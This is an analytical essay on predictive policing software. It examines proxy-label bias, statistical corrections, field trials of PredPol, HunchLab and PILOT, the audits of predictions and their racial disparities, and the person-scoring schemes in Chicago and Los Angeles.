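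Developers can also choose to predict crimes whose records depend less on patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field experiment in Pittsburgh, gives this as a reason for forecasting serious offences. The models could also use certain types of emergency call as early signs of later crime. But using calls as an input does not fill gaps in the label, because the program still learns to predict the crimes police recorded.

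Evidence from 16 states suggests that arrests for violence are a better basis for person-based scores than arrests for any offence. Using convictions instead would not remove differences in detection rates, because offences that never led to an arrest would still be missing from the data.

### Statistical corrections

The simplest correction is to drop features that mainly track enforcement, such as whether an arrest took place in a heavily policed district. As the theorem on proxy labels showed, this can make a score better at predicting offending, but the developer has to assume how those features relate to offending. Developers of patrol software cannot drop location, because location is what the software predicts.

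Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, keep the neighbourhood in the model and try to estimate the gap between arrests and offending. Their method treats true behaviour as an unknown quantity that the program must infer. For arrests, they use the earlier equations linking enforcement Z, behaviour B and arrests A. In those equations, α is the effect of enforcement on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. With u and e again standing for other influences and chance, substituting the equation for B into the one for A gives

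A = (α + γβ)Z + γu + e

Arrest data therefore show the combined effect of neighbourhood on arrests, α + γβ, but not how much of it comes from policing and how much from behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the combined effect is 0.48. These values fit a city where α is 0.48 and β is 0, so that behaviour is unrelated to neighbourhood enforcement. They fit equally well with a city where α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, so that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods offend more.

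A Bayesian model handles such unknowns with priors, ranges of plausible values that the analyst supplies in advance. The program narrows these ranges where the data are informative, and otherwise the answer depends on the prior. Mikhaeil and colleagues needed strong priors for both β and γ, and in their simulation they centred these on the true values.

With that help, the model predicted behaviour better than ordinary regressions trained on arrests, whether or not they included neighbourhood as a variable. It did about as well as a model trained on true behaviour, and its errors no longer depended on how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood. When the researchers supplied a wrong value for β, the systematic errors returned. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the true crime rate, and that getting these assumptions right may be unrealistic for crime.

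The method looks more practical in medicine. The same researchers used it to predict diabetes from past diagnoses, which miss an estimated 29% of diabetics without health insurance and 16% of those with it. They used those estimates to set the correction, and blood tests, which have no equivalent for crime, confirmed that the corrected predictions were close to the truth.

When analysts cannot justify a single value, they can use sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with a range of assumptions. Suppose a model gives one man a 12% chance of arrest and another a 6% chance. The comparison of their risks of offending depends on how likely police are to detect each man's offences:

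| First man's detection rate compared with the second's | First man's risk of offending compared with the second's |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2 times as high |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.33 times as high |
| 2 times as high | Equal |
| 3 times as high | Two-thirds as high |

The ranking is wrong only if the first man's detection rate is more than twice the second's. That is quite possible for marijuana, because Butcher and colleagues estimated that police recorded Black residents' use at more than twice the White rate in most counties. A ratio that large is harder to believe for serious violence. Sensitivity analysis can identify the scores that depend on an assumption nobody can defend, but it cannot determine who is more likely to offend. The analyst still needs outside evidence to choose a reasonable range for the ratio.

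The filter that Ensign and colleagues designed for incidents that police discover requires data on where patrols went. It can stop forecasts from reinforcing themselves, but it does not correct for crimes that victims don't report.

### Using forecasts to study the police

Some researchers use models to look for problems in the records without correcting them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that compares each area's pattern of recorded crime with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern may be worth investigating, but according to the paper, it doesn't estimate missing crime or prove unequal treatment.

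The best-known attempt is a program that Rotaru and colleagues described in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. It forecast violent and property crime in Chicago about a week ahead, in squares roughly 1,000 feet across. They trained it on three years of police records and tested it on the next year's. It learned how recorded events in one part of the city tended to precede events in another, sometimes several miles away.

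The program was good at ranking days with a recorded crime above days without one, with an average AUC of about 0.9. AUC measures this ranking, not the share of warnings that were correct. To catch 80% of recorded crimes in Chicago, the program also had to flag about a third of the days without one. Crimes were recorded on only about 7% of days, so it gave roughly five false alarms for every correct warning. Even with the most favourable cut-off, fewer than half of the warnings were correct.

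The researchers also reported 93% and 94% accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right. A program that never predicted crime would score about the same, because most squares have no crime on most days. The test also left out squares with crime on fewer than 5% of days. The AUC is still impressive, and it was between 0.86 and 0.90 in seven other US cities. But all of these figures measure how well the model predicted police records.

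To study enforcement, the researchers modelled arrests separately from crimes. When they raised the crime rate in the model by up to 10%, predicted arrests tended to rise in wealthier neighbourhoods and fall in poorer ones. They concluded that when crime increases, police move resources towards wealthier areas.

That is a lot to infer from a forecasting model, because the patterns it learned in which events follow each other don't necessarily show what police would do if crime really increased. A simpler check on the raw data is more persuasive. Between February and summer, recorded crime rose by similar percentages in rich and poor parts of Chicago, but arrests per crime rose in the wealthier areas relative to the city average and fell elsewhere.

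Other explanations are still possible. The mix of offences may change differently in each area over the summer, or witnesses may become more or less willing to help. The researchers had no data on where officers were. They also argued that residents have little choice about reporting the crimes in the study. That is doubtful for burglary and simple assault, because victims report fewer than half of each.

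If the finding is right, the chance of an arrest depends on a neighbourhood's wealth and on how busy the police are, which is another reason not to treat arrests as a measure of crime. The finding does not provide a way to correct the forecasts. The researchers doubted that any cleaning or statistical control could reliably remove the effects of unequal reporting and surveillance from crime data.

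Papachristos (2022), in *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, a commentary in the same journal, called the program more accurate than earlier tools but warned that misuse of the findings could do more harm than good. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed people in Chicago about the algorithm and described widespread disagreement over how to respond to evidence of bias. One risk is that officials will read the fall in arrests in poorer neighbourhoods as a reason to send more patrols there, although the researchers had warned against that reading.

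## Trials and audits of place-based forecasting

Researchers have tested patrol forecasts by checking whether police later recorded crimes in the squares the software flagged, whether crime fell when officers patrolled those squares, or which residents received the extra policing. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another. An accurate map won't prevent crime if officers ignore it, and patrols that prevent crime may still lead to unfair arrests. Nearly all these tests count only the crimes that police recorded.

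### Accuracy in Los Angeles and Kent

In trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with police crime analysts. Two of the paper's seven authors had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police in Los Angeles and Kent.

For every shift, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 squares in a police area. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on this and mostly chose places with recent crimes. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours placing 80 squares and relied mainly on where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked.

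Patrols might deter crime and make a good forecast look wrong, so the researchers scored maps that officers had not seen. In Kent, officers saw neither map during the 58 days of the test. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day which map officers received, and the researchers scored the other one. This gave them 117 days for each method. The table shows the share of the target crimes, mainly burglaries and vehicle crimes, that fell inside the squares:

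| Police area | Algorithm | Analyst | Map of the past week's crimes | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm's lead over the analysts was statistically significant in all three areas on a one-sided test, which checked only whether the algorithm did better. With a two-sided test, the two Kent results would narrowly miss the usual threshold. But the algorithm also correctly predicted about twice as many crimes as the analysts in all three Los Angeles divisions on days when officers had the maps, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck.

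The source of the algorithm's advantage is less clear. The algorithm used a year of records, while the Los Angeles analysts concentrated on recent crimes and changed most of their squares every day. In Southwest, only 27% of an analyst's squares stayed on the map the next day, compared with nearly all of the algorithm's. The algorithm may have done better largely because it kept selecting squares that had a lot of crime all year. The researchers could have tested this by comparing it with a plain map of the past year's crimes, but they compared accuracy only with maps of the past three and seven days. They cite earlier studies in which statistical models outperformed standard hot-spot maps on historical data.

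### Checking predictions in Plainfield

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the same software but told The Markup that they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This made the city useful for an accuracy test, because patrols could have prevented few of the predicted crimes. Reporters obtained 23,760 predictions for 25 February to 18 December 2018. They removed 129 predictions because an officer had visited the square during the shift, and compared the rest with the city's crime reports.

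A prediction counted as correct if police received a report of the right type of crime, during the right shift, inside the predicted square. The company's squares were supposed to be 500 feet on a side, but the reporters used 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses. The larger size was reasonable, since a burglary across the road from a square would otherwise have counted as a miss.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Correct predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes the software predicted |
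|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All types predicted, including vehicle theft and gun crime | 23,631 | Under 1% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The low success rate became the headline of The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). But the software made about 70 predictions for every crime of the types it covered, so even one correct prediction for each of the 336 crimes would have given a success rate of only 1.4%. On the same basis, the limit for burglary was 1.1%. Overlapping predictions could raise these limits somewhat, but if a forecast flags 80 small squares a day in a city with about one such crime a day, nearly all of its predictions will be wrong.

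The share of crimes predicted is more informative when compared with chance. The software flagged about 19 squares a day for robbery and assault. At the reporters' enlarged size, these covered at most 4% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles. Squares placed at random would therefore have predicted no more than about 4% of those crimes, and the software predicted 14%. For burglary, it flagged about 34 squares a day, or up to 7% of the city, and predicted 7% of the crimes. Each square was active for only one shift of nearly 12 hours, so random squares would probably have done worse than these upper limits. The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault, although 20 correctly predicted crimes is a small number to judge by.

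The Plainfield audit had no analyst place the same number of squares for comparison, so it cannot show whether the software was worse than a person. In the Southwest division during the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm correctly predicted 46 crimes with about 4,700 squares, a success rate of roughly 1%. The analyst's rate was about 0.4%. Both would count as terrible by the measure in the headline, although the algorithm was more than twice as accurate as the analyst.

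A better objection is that officers may already know what the map shows. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which used the software and later dropped it, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers routinely questioned the predictions and that many thought their own experience led them to similar conclusions. The analysts in the Los Angeles trial did worse than the algorithm, but they had to choose exactly 20 squares for each shift. Across the five police areas, between 8% and 19% of their squares had no target crime at any time during the experiment.

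### Did crime fall in Los Angeles?

The accuracy results come from maps that officers did not have. To find out whether patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime, Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 division-days, officers received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same apart from the position of the squares, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. This is a strong design because officers could not deliberately try harder on the algorithm's days.

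The result that PredPol's supporters usually quote is a 7.4% fall in crime. It comes from this equation, which the researchers fitted separately for each kind of map:

Y = μ + βX + ε

Y is the number of target crimes in a division that day, and X is the number of minutes officers spent in the squares. μ is the expected daily number of target crimes with no such patrols, β is the change in crime for each minute of patrol, and ε is chance variation. For the algorithm's map, β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average patrol level of about half an hour per square per day, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58.

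The estimate for the algorithm's maps is imprecise. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, was 0.00043, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in crime of about 1% to a fall of about 14%. For the analysts' maps, the estimated fall was 3.5%, with an interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 4%. The difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original paper, later acknowledged that the trial was not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did.

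The method is also flawed because the random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went there between calls, and they had less time to do so on days with more crime. Busy days would therefore tend to combine many crimes with few minutes of patrol, which would produce a negative β even if the patrols had no effect. The researchers noted that calls for service seemed to determine how long officers stayed, but the equation does not correct for this.

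A simple comparison of the two kinds of day avoids that problem, because chance alone decided which days were which. These are the target crimes per day, calculated from the counts in the paper:

| Division | Algorithm's map | Analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| All three | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Crime was no lower on the algorithm's days. The counts leave out some shifts in Southwest when the analyst had placed fewer than 20 squares, so the analyst's figure there should be a little higher. The trial was also too small to detect the difference of about 4% between the maps that the headline estimates imply. The trial therefore does not show that the algorithm failed, but the 7.4% figure depends on comparing days when officers had more free time with days when they had less, rather than on the randomisation.

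The paper projected that patrols guided by the algorithm would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year in the costs of crime, compared with no patrols in the squares. The same calculation gives $8.2 million for patrols guided by the analysts' maps, so even if every estimate is right, only about half of the $17.3 million would come from switching to the software.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial of a programme called Predictive Intelligence Led Operational Targeting, or PILOT. Each month, the department identified small areas at higher risk of property crime and sent special operations teams there, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary by a university centre that reviews policing research. The inputs included past property crimes, juvenile arrest records and calls about disorder, so the forecasts drew partly on records that depend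 on police activity.

Three districts used the forecasts for seven months, while three others continued to plan their special operations with conventional maps of past crimes. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, a RAND report, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts, even though all three had used the prediction method as planned.

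One explanation given in the evaluation is low statistical power. Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect, and it is low when there are few districts and few crimes. The result is therefore weak evidence that PILOT did nothing. It does count against any claim that forecasts produce a large and dependable fall in crime compared with the ordinary maps that Shreveport police were already using.

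In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues tested what officers should do with a forecast. Their experiment, which they published in full in 2021, used HunchLab's forecasts and randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups:

- In "awareness" districts, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call.
- In "marked car" districts, the police also dedicated a patrol car to those areas.
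- In "unmarked car" districts, the dedicated officers drove an ordinary-looking car and often wore plain clothes.
- In control districts, police worked as usual and had no access to the software.

The experiment lasted three months for property crime and another three for violent crime. According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, dispatchers did not send the dedicated cars to ordinary calls, though the officers could help colleagues with property or violent crimes in their areas. The officers therefore had much more time to spend in the predicted squares than those in Los Angeles, who visited between calls.

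With marked cars, property crime in the predicted areas was 31% lower than expected. None of the other methods produced a meaningful reduction, and in some results violent crime was higher than expected. Ratcliffe and colleagues thought the fall in property crime was probably too small to affect a whole district, let alone the city.

The 31% is also uncertain, because the squares were small and few crimes happened in them. Suppose a group of squares would normally have 20 burglaries and thefts during a trial. The count could vary from 12 to 29 by chance alone, so a 30% fall, to 14, would not be unusual. The researchers therefore warned against stating categorically that the marked cars had reduced crime, although they thought the evidence suggested they had.

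Even if the marked cars did work, the trial does not show how much the forecast contributed, because no group of districts sent marked cars to places an analyst had chosen or to last year's hot spots. Officers in the awareness districts had the forecast without the car, and crime did not fall noticeably there. The results most naturally suggest that a visible police car with no other duties can deter theft, which criminologists had already found in trials of ordinary hot-spot patrols.

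In a Philadelphia trial described by Mohler and colleagues, new recruits patrolled hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Crime there was 23% lower than in comparable hot spots. The trial's researchers had chosen the hot spots by adding up three years of past crimes, with more weight on recent years.

Taylor and Ratcliffe later argued that researchers should consider forecasting for larger areas, since nobody has made a convincing case that any particular size of square matches how crime happens. Larger areas contain more crimes, so a trial has a better chance of detecting an effect. But the same patrol car would have more streets to cover, which might weaken the effect.

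### Crime in one department's PredPol squares

Jabri found that serious crime fell by about three crimes per 1,000 squares in each shift in squares shown on officers' PredPol maps, a large fall relative to the average of about nine for such squares. The confidence interval runs from almost no change to a fall of nearly six. The total fall was larger when she included the eight neighbouring squares, so the patrols do not seem to have pushed crime into nearby areas.

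This is some of the better evidence that marking a square on the map can reduce crime there. But the department did not record where its cars went, so Jabri had to infer that officers followed the map, partly from a rise in reports of gunfire in the mapped squares. She also could not compare the software's squares with squares chosen by analysts. Like the result for marked cars in Philadelphia, this one supports sending patrols to risky places more than it supports choosing those places with an algorithm.

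### Which neighbourhoods the software picked

In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo published an analysis of PredPol predictions that the company had left on an unsecured server. Reporters found the files through a link on the Los Angeles police website. After removing trial periods and agencies with less than six months of data, they had 5.9 million predictions for 38 US agencies, covering nearly three years. They compared the residents of neighbourhoods that had many predictions with the residents of neighbourhoods that had few.

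Across the data, neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents tended to have more predictions, as did poorer ones. Many Whiter and richer areas went years without any, while a few neighbourhoods had more than 11,000. The local figures include these:

| City | Neighbourhoods with the most predictions, compared with the city average |
|---|---|
| Portage, Michigan | Nine times the proportion of Black residents |
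| Haverhill, Massachusetts | Three times the Latino population and twice the low-income population |
| Elgin, Illinois | More than twice the percentage of Latino residents and twice as many low-income residents |
| Birmingham, Alabama | About twice the Latino population |

In Elgin, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly White area about four miles away.

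MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data incomplete and erroneous, though the company did not dispute that the reports were genuine. He complained that the files for at least 20 departments included predictions from after their contracts had ended, but the reporters had already removed those. When asked about the disparities, he said the software mirrored reported crime and helped protect the neighbourhoods most at risk.

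These figures alone do not refute his reply, because they compare each neighbourhood's residents with the city average without comparing its predictions with the amount of crime there. If a poor neighbourhood has three times as many burglaries per household as the rest of a city, an accurate forecast will flag it more often. To show that the software flagged poor neighbourhoods too often, the reporters would have needed a measure of crime that did not depend on who calls the police. Even an accurate forecast may still be unfair, because residents who have done nothing wrong also live with the extra patrols.

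In a 2018 conference paper, the company's founders calculated that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino people in Indianapolis up to 400% more than White people. They also designed a version that spread predictions more evenly. It matched later crime reports less well than the original, but they thought it might still be more accurate than human predictions. MacDonald said the company did not adopt this version because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Robert Cheetham, the creator of HunchLab, said his company did even out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods.

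The leaked files show where the software suggested patrols but don't record where officers went. In 11 cities that supplied arrest records, neighbourhoods with many predictions generally had high arrest rates. But The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may already have been patrolling these places, or they may have been ignoring the predictions. In Elgin, a deputy chief said officers spent so much time at the Buena Vista complex because of police programmes there. Unfair predictions do less harm if officers ignore them, but they can still give police a reason to continue what they were doing.

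### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues, two of them PredPol's founders, used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. They counted arrests for all offences on days when officers had the algorithm's map and on days when they had the analyst's. These are the totals for the three divisions, with the algorithm's days in North Hollywood scaled up to match the number of analyst days:

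| People arrested | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |

The racial mix of arrests was almost identical on analyst days and algorithm days. This is consistent with the choice of map making no difference, but even a strong effect inside the squares would barely have changed the totals, because only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place there. If the algorithm had led to 157 extra arrests, all of Black people, the Black share would have risen from 41% to less than 43%.

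Inside the squares, the number of arrests nearly doubled:

| People arrested inside the squares | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

The authors found no significant change in the racial mix of arrests after allowing for differences between divisions, but there were so few arrests that they could have missed a moderate change. Even an unchanged mix can mean an unequal burden, since there were 100 more arrests of Black people in these squares and 12 more of White people.

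They attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's squares. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill. But the crime counts behind these ratios are hard to understand. The paper lists 714 crimes of all types in the algorithm's squares in Foothill, which covered less than 1% of the division. At the citywide rate it gives, an average division would have had only about 1,500 crimes in those 62 days. The count may cover a longer period, but the paper does not explain it, so the ratios deserve less weight than the arrest counts.

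The trial could detect only differences between using the algorithm's map and using an analyst's, so it would miss any bias present under both. If officers arrest Black residents too readily wherever they patrol, the racial mix of arrests will look the same on both kinds of day. Each division also received 20 squares whichever map it used, so the trial could not show whether the software would move patrols from one part of the city to another. It also could not show the effect of several years of retraining. The authors acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

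Jabri studied the effect of a square being on the map at all, and her results are less reassuring. In the mapped squares, arrests of White people for serious violence fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally. This difference was only marginally significant in the mapped squares, but clearer when she included neighbouring ones. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents seemed to rise, while she found no significant change for White or Hispanic people. The numbers are small and come from one department. Her findings are consistent with the Los Angeles result, because a map can affect Black and White residents differently whether an analyst or an algorithm draws it.

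### Why Los Angeles stopped using PredPol

Los Angeles police kept using PredPol for years after the trial, and civil liberties groups pressed the city to examine it. In response, the Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General produced the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), which covered PredPol and a separate programme with its own patrol zones and lists of individuals.

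The reviewers found that targeted crime generally fell as police presence increased across the two location-based programmes combined. Results were mixed for separate areas and three-month periods, and the reviewers warned against strong conclusions because many other factors affect crime. Officers usually spent little time in the designated places. Much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or only driving through, and the automatic location data sometimes disagreed with officers' manual entries. Because of these problems with the records, the city could not tell whether the software worked, and critics could not show how much policing it had caused.

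Seven months later, the department announced changes to the programme. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, defended location-based strategies and denied that PredPol unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods. The department stopped using the software in April 2020, a decision Moore attributed to the financial pressure of the pandemic, not the criticism. Campaigners had demanded its removal for years, and the lack of proof that it reduced crime must have made it easier to cut.

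### Newer systems

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, ResourceRouter. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the source code of Geolitica's prediction model. The Los Angeles trial and the Plainfield audit are therefore weak evidence about the software those customers now have. The Philadelphia experiment is more relevant because ResourceRouter grew out of HunchLab, which SoundThinking bought in 2018. But that experiment tested an earlier version, and its only promising result depended on giving the forecast areas their own patrol car.

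In August 2025 the UK government announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to identify where crime is likely to happen. It set aside an initial £4 million for prototypes and aimed to have the map working by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. Unlike PredPol, it would use records about individuals, so it would be affected by the same differences in detection rates as person-based scores.

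The earlier Kent trial offers little guidance for the new map because it tested other software and never sent officers to the squares. A useful trial would compare the new map with a plain map of the past year's crimes, give both the same number of patrols, and record where officers went and whom they stopped. None of the trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport or Philadelphia did all of this.

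## Lists that score individuals

Police have ranked people as well as places. When software flags the wrong person, officers may keep coming to his home or treat him as a suspect, which can do more harm than an unneeded patrol on a street. The most closely studied list of this kind is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police used in various versions from 2012 to 2019.

### How Chicago scored people

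A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model with $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The first version estimated only a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, as Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) describe in *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND evaluation.

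That version counted two kinds of link in five years of arrest records. Suppose police arrest Adam and Ben together, and someone later kills Ben. Adam then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police also arrested Carl with Adam on another occasion, Carl has a second-degree link. Recent links counted for more, and the estimated risk rose more and more steeply as links accumulated. For some people with many links, the formula gave a risk thousands of times that of the general public. Such high estimates were probably an artefact of the curve, so the highest score on the list was "500+".

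Homicide victimisation is an unusually good label, because police learn of nearly all killings and their patrols do not determine who counts as a victim. But both inputs came from arrests. Friends in a heavily policed district may be arrested together several times, while friends who behave the same way elsewhere never are. If a member of each group then dies by homicide, only the friends with joint arrests get higher scores. A model that also had data on how heavily police patrolled each district might have learned to discount some links, but this one had only the two counts.

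Later versions predicted whether a person would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or offender in a shooting, within 18 months. This brought policing back into the label, since a record can name an offender only if police think they know who fired. The last two versions used these inputs:

- how often the person had been a victim of a shooting, or of an aggravated assault or battery;
- age at latest arrest, and arrests for violence and weapons offences;
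- the trend in the person's involvement in crime incidents;
- drug arrests and gang affiliation, which the developers dropped from the final version.

Arrests also determined who got a score. The model scored everyone whom police had arrested at least once in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Police assigned identification numbers only to people they had arrested and fingerprinted, so the system included a person with one arrest for a non-violent misdemeanour but not a gunshot victim with no arrests.

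### What police did with the scores

In March 2013 the department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people. Each of the 22 districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers plus anyone else with the maximum score, but headquarters staff changed some names using their own judgement.

Commanders got little guidance on how to use the list. In seven districts, they assigned officers to find the people on it. In ten, they had officers make contact if they happened to notice someone listed, and the other five did some of both. Saunders and colleagues also sat in on management meetings, where most commanders' presentations did not mention the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences.

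The department later used the scores more widely. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that police used them to help decide whom to refer to a programme of warnings and social services, and that commanders could use them to pick people for tougher prosecution. From March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Any sworn officer could look up a score, but many officers did not understand what the scores meant. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while 16% were listed as confirmed members in the department's data.

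### Did the Chicago pilot prevent shootings?

To test the 2013 pilot, Saunders and colleagues used the fact that some people with high scores had not made the list. They took 17,754 other people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrest history and risk score. They then compared the two groups over the following year. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more likely for listed people:

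| Outcome within a year | Ratio, listed people to comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Police recorded a street contact | 1.48 | Yes |
| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | No |

The list brought people more attention from police but no detectable protection from violence. The estimates for victims are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for shootings runs from about 0.4 to 1.8, so the pilot could have prevented many shootings or done some harm. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested a start date several months earlier.

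The result for shooting arrests is also less certain than it looks from the ratio alone. It is based on nine arrests of listed people and five of people in the matched group, and the ratio's confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers tested five measures of gun violence, and this result would narrowly miss statistical significance after a standard correction for multiple tests.

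If the effect is real, the Chicago police's explanation is plausible: after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. Listed people would then be more likely to be caught, even if they committed no more shootings than before. Using the list this way might help police solve cases, but it makes the model's accuracy harder to check. If everyone arrested is counted as an offender, officers can make the list's predictions come true by looking for suspects on it.

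The first version of the list identified people at high risk of being killed but missed almost all the victims. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were among the 426 people on the list. The evaluation describes the listed people's risk as 233 times that of the average resident, but its own figures show that this ratio compares them with residents who had no criminal record. Their risk was about 50 times that of the city as a whole. Even so, more than 99% of the people on the list did not become homicide victims that year.

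The developers later improved the model and reported that 29% of the 400 top-ranked people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a very high rate. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five. The department was already using the fifth version when RAND published its results on the first.

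### Why Chicago's programme ended

Chicago's police told the Inspector General in August 2019 that they would close the programme, and they closed it on 1 November. Federal funding had run out at the end of September, and the department had never obtained the model from the university, so it could not easily have continued the programme alone.

The Inspector General's review, published the following January, found that the scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. People kept high scores after years without an arrest, and people arrested since the last update had no current score. A few records showed criminal activity after the person's death.

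The reviewers also objected that the model counted an arrest the same way whether it led to a conviction, an acquittal or no charges. The score could help decide who received an official warning, and department rules allowed harsher charges against people who were later arrested after a warning. A person could therefore face a heavier charge partly because of an earlier arrest for something they had not done.

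The Inspector General recommended that any future model treat arrests that led to convictions differently from those that did not, but took no position on whether an arrest by itself predicts involvement in a shooting. This change would reduce the harm from mistaken arrests, but not the harm from unequal detection rates.

### Los Angeles: points for meeting the police

Operation LASER, which began in one division of Los Angeles in 2011 and had spread to 16 of 21 by the time of the city's 2019 review, scored people with a simple checklist. Its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people, and then awarded points:

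- 5 for gang membership;
- 5 for being on parole or probation;
- 5 for any past arrest with a handgun;
- 5 for any violent crime on the person's record;
- 1 for each "quality police contact" in the past two years.

The 12 people with the most points in each area were labeled "chronic offenders". Officers received a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent contacts. It stated that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop.

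The points in this scheme were not derived from outcomes. They look like round numbers that somebody chose without estimating how well a police contact predicts violence. Yet contacts could matter a lot to the ranking, because everyone who met all four of the other criteria got exactly 20 points from them, and only contacts could separate those people. An officer told Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studied the department for two and a half years, that they needed "something to pull them apart".

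The same officer said that every contact earned a point. Another explained that officers might stop a high scorer one day for jaywalking and the next for not using a turn signal, and added, "So that's two points." Brayne called this a feedback loop, because a high score leads to more stops, which raise the score further.

Suppose two men each have 10 points for gang membership and a violent record, and that 15 points is enough to make the list. Neither commits another offence.

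| | Man A | Man B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for gang membership and record | 10 | 10 |
| Stops in the past two years | 5 | 2 |
| Score | 15 (listed) | 12 (not listed) |
| Stops in the next two years | 12 | 2 |
| Score two years later | 22 (listed) | 12 (not listed) |

Police may have stopped Man A five times only because he walks home along a busy patrol route. Once he is on the list, officers look for him and stop him every two months. His original five stops drop out of the score after two years, but by then he has 12 new ones. He will stay on the list as long as officers keep stopping him, however well he behaves.

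This depends on what counts as a contact. Department staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General that only contacts connected to a gun counted, in which case jaywalking stops would have added nothing. But none of the department's documents defined the term, and the reviewers found that areas chose people inconsistently. The officers Brayne interviewed may well have used a looser rule.

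The loop was probably not typical. The city's reviewers found that most chronic offenders had few or no contacts with the police, and that officers often reported looking for someone without finding him. Most of the stops and arrests in the records had no clear connection to the programme. The rules could trap a person on the list, but nobody has established how many people this happened to.

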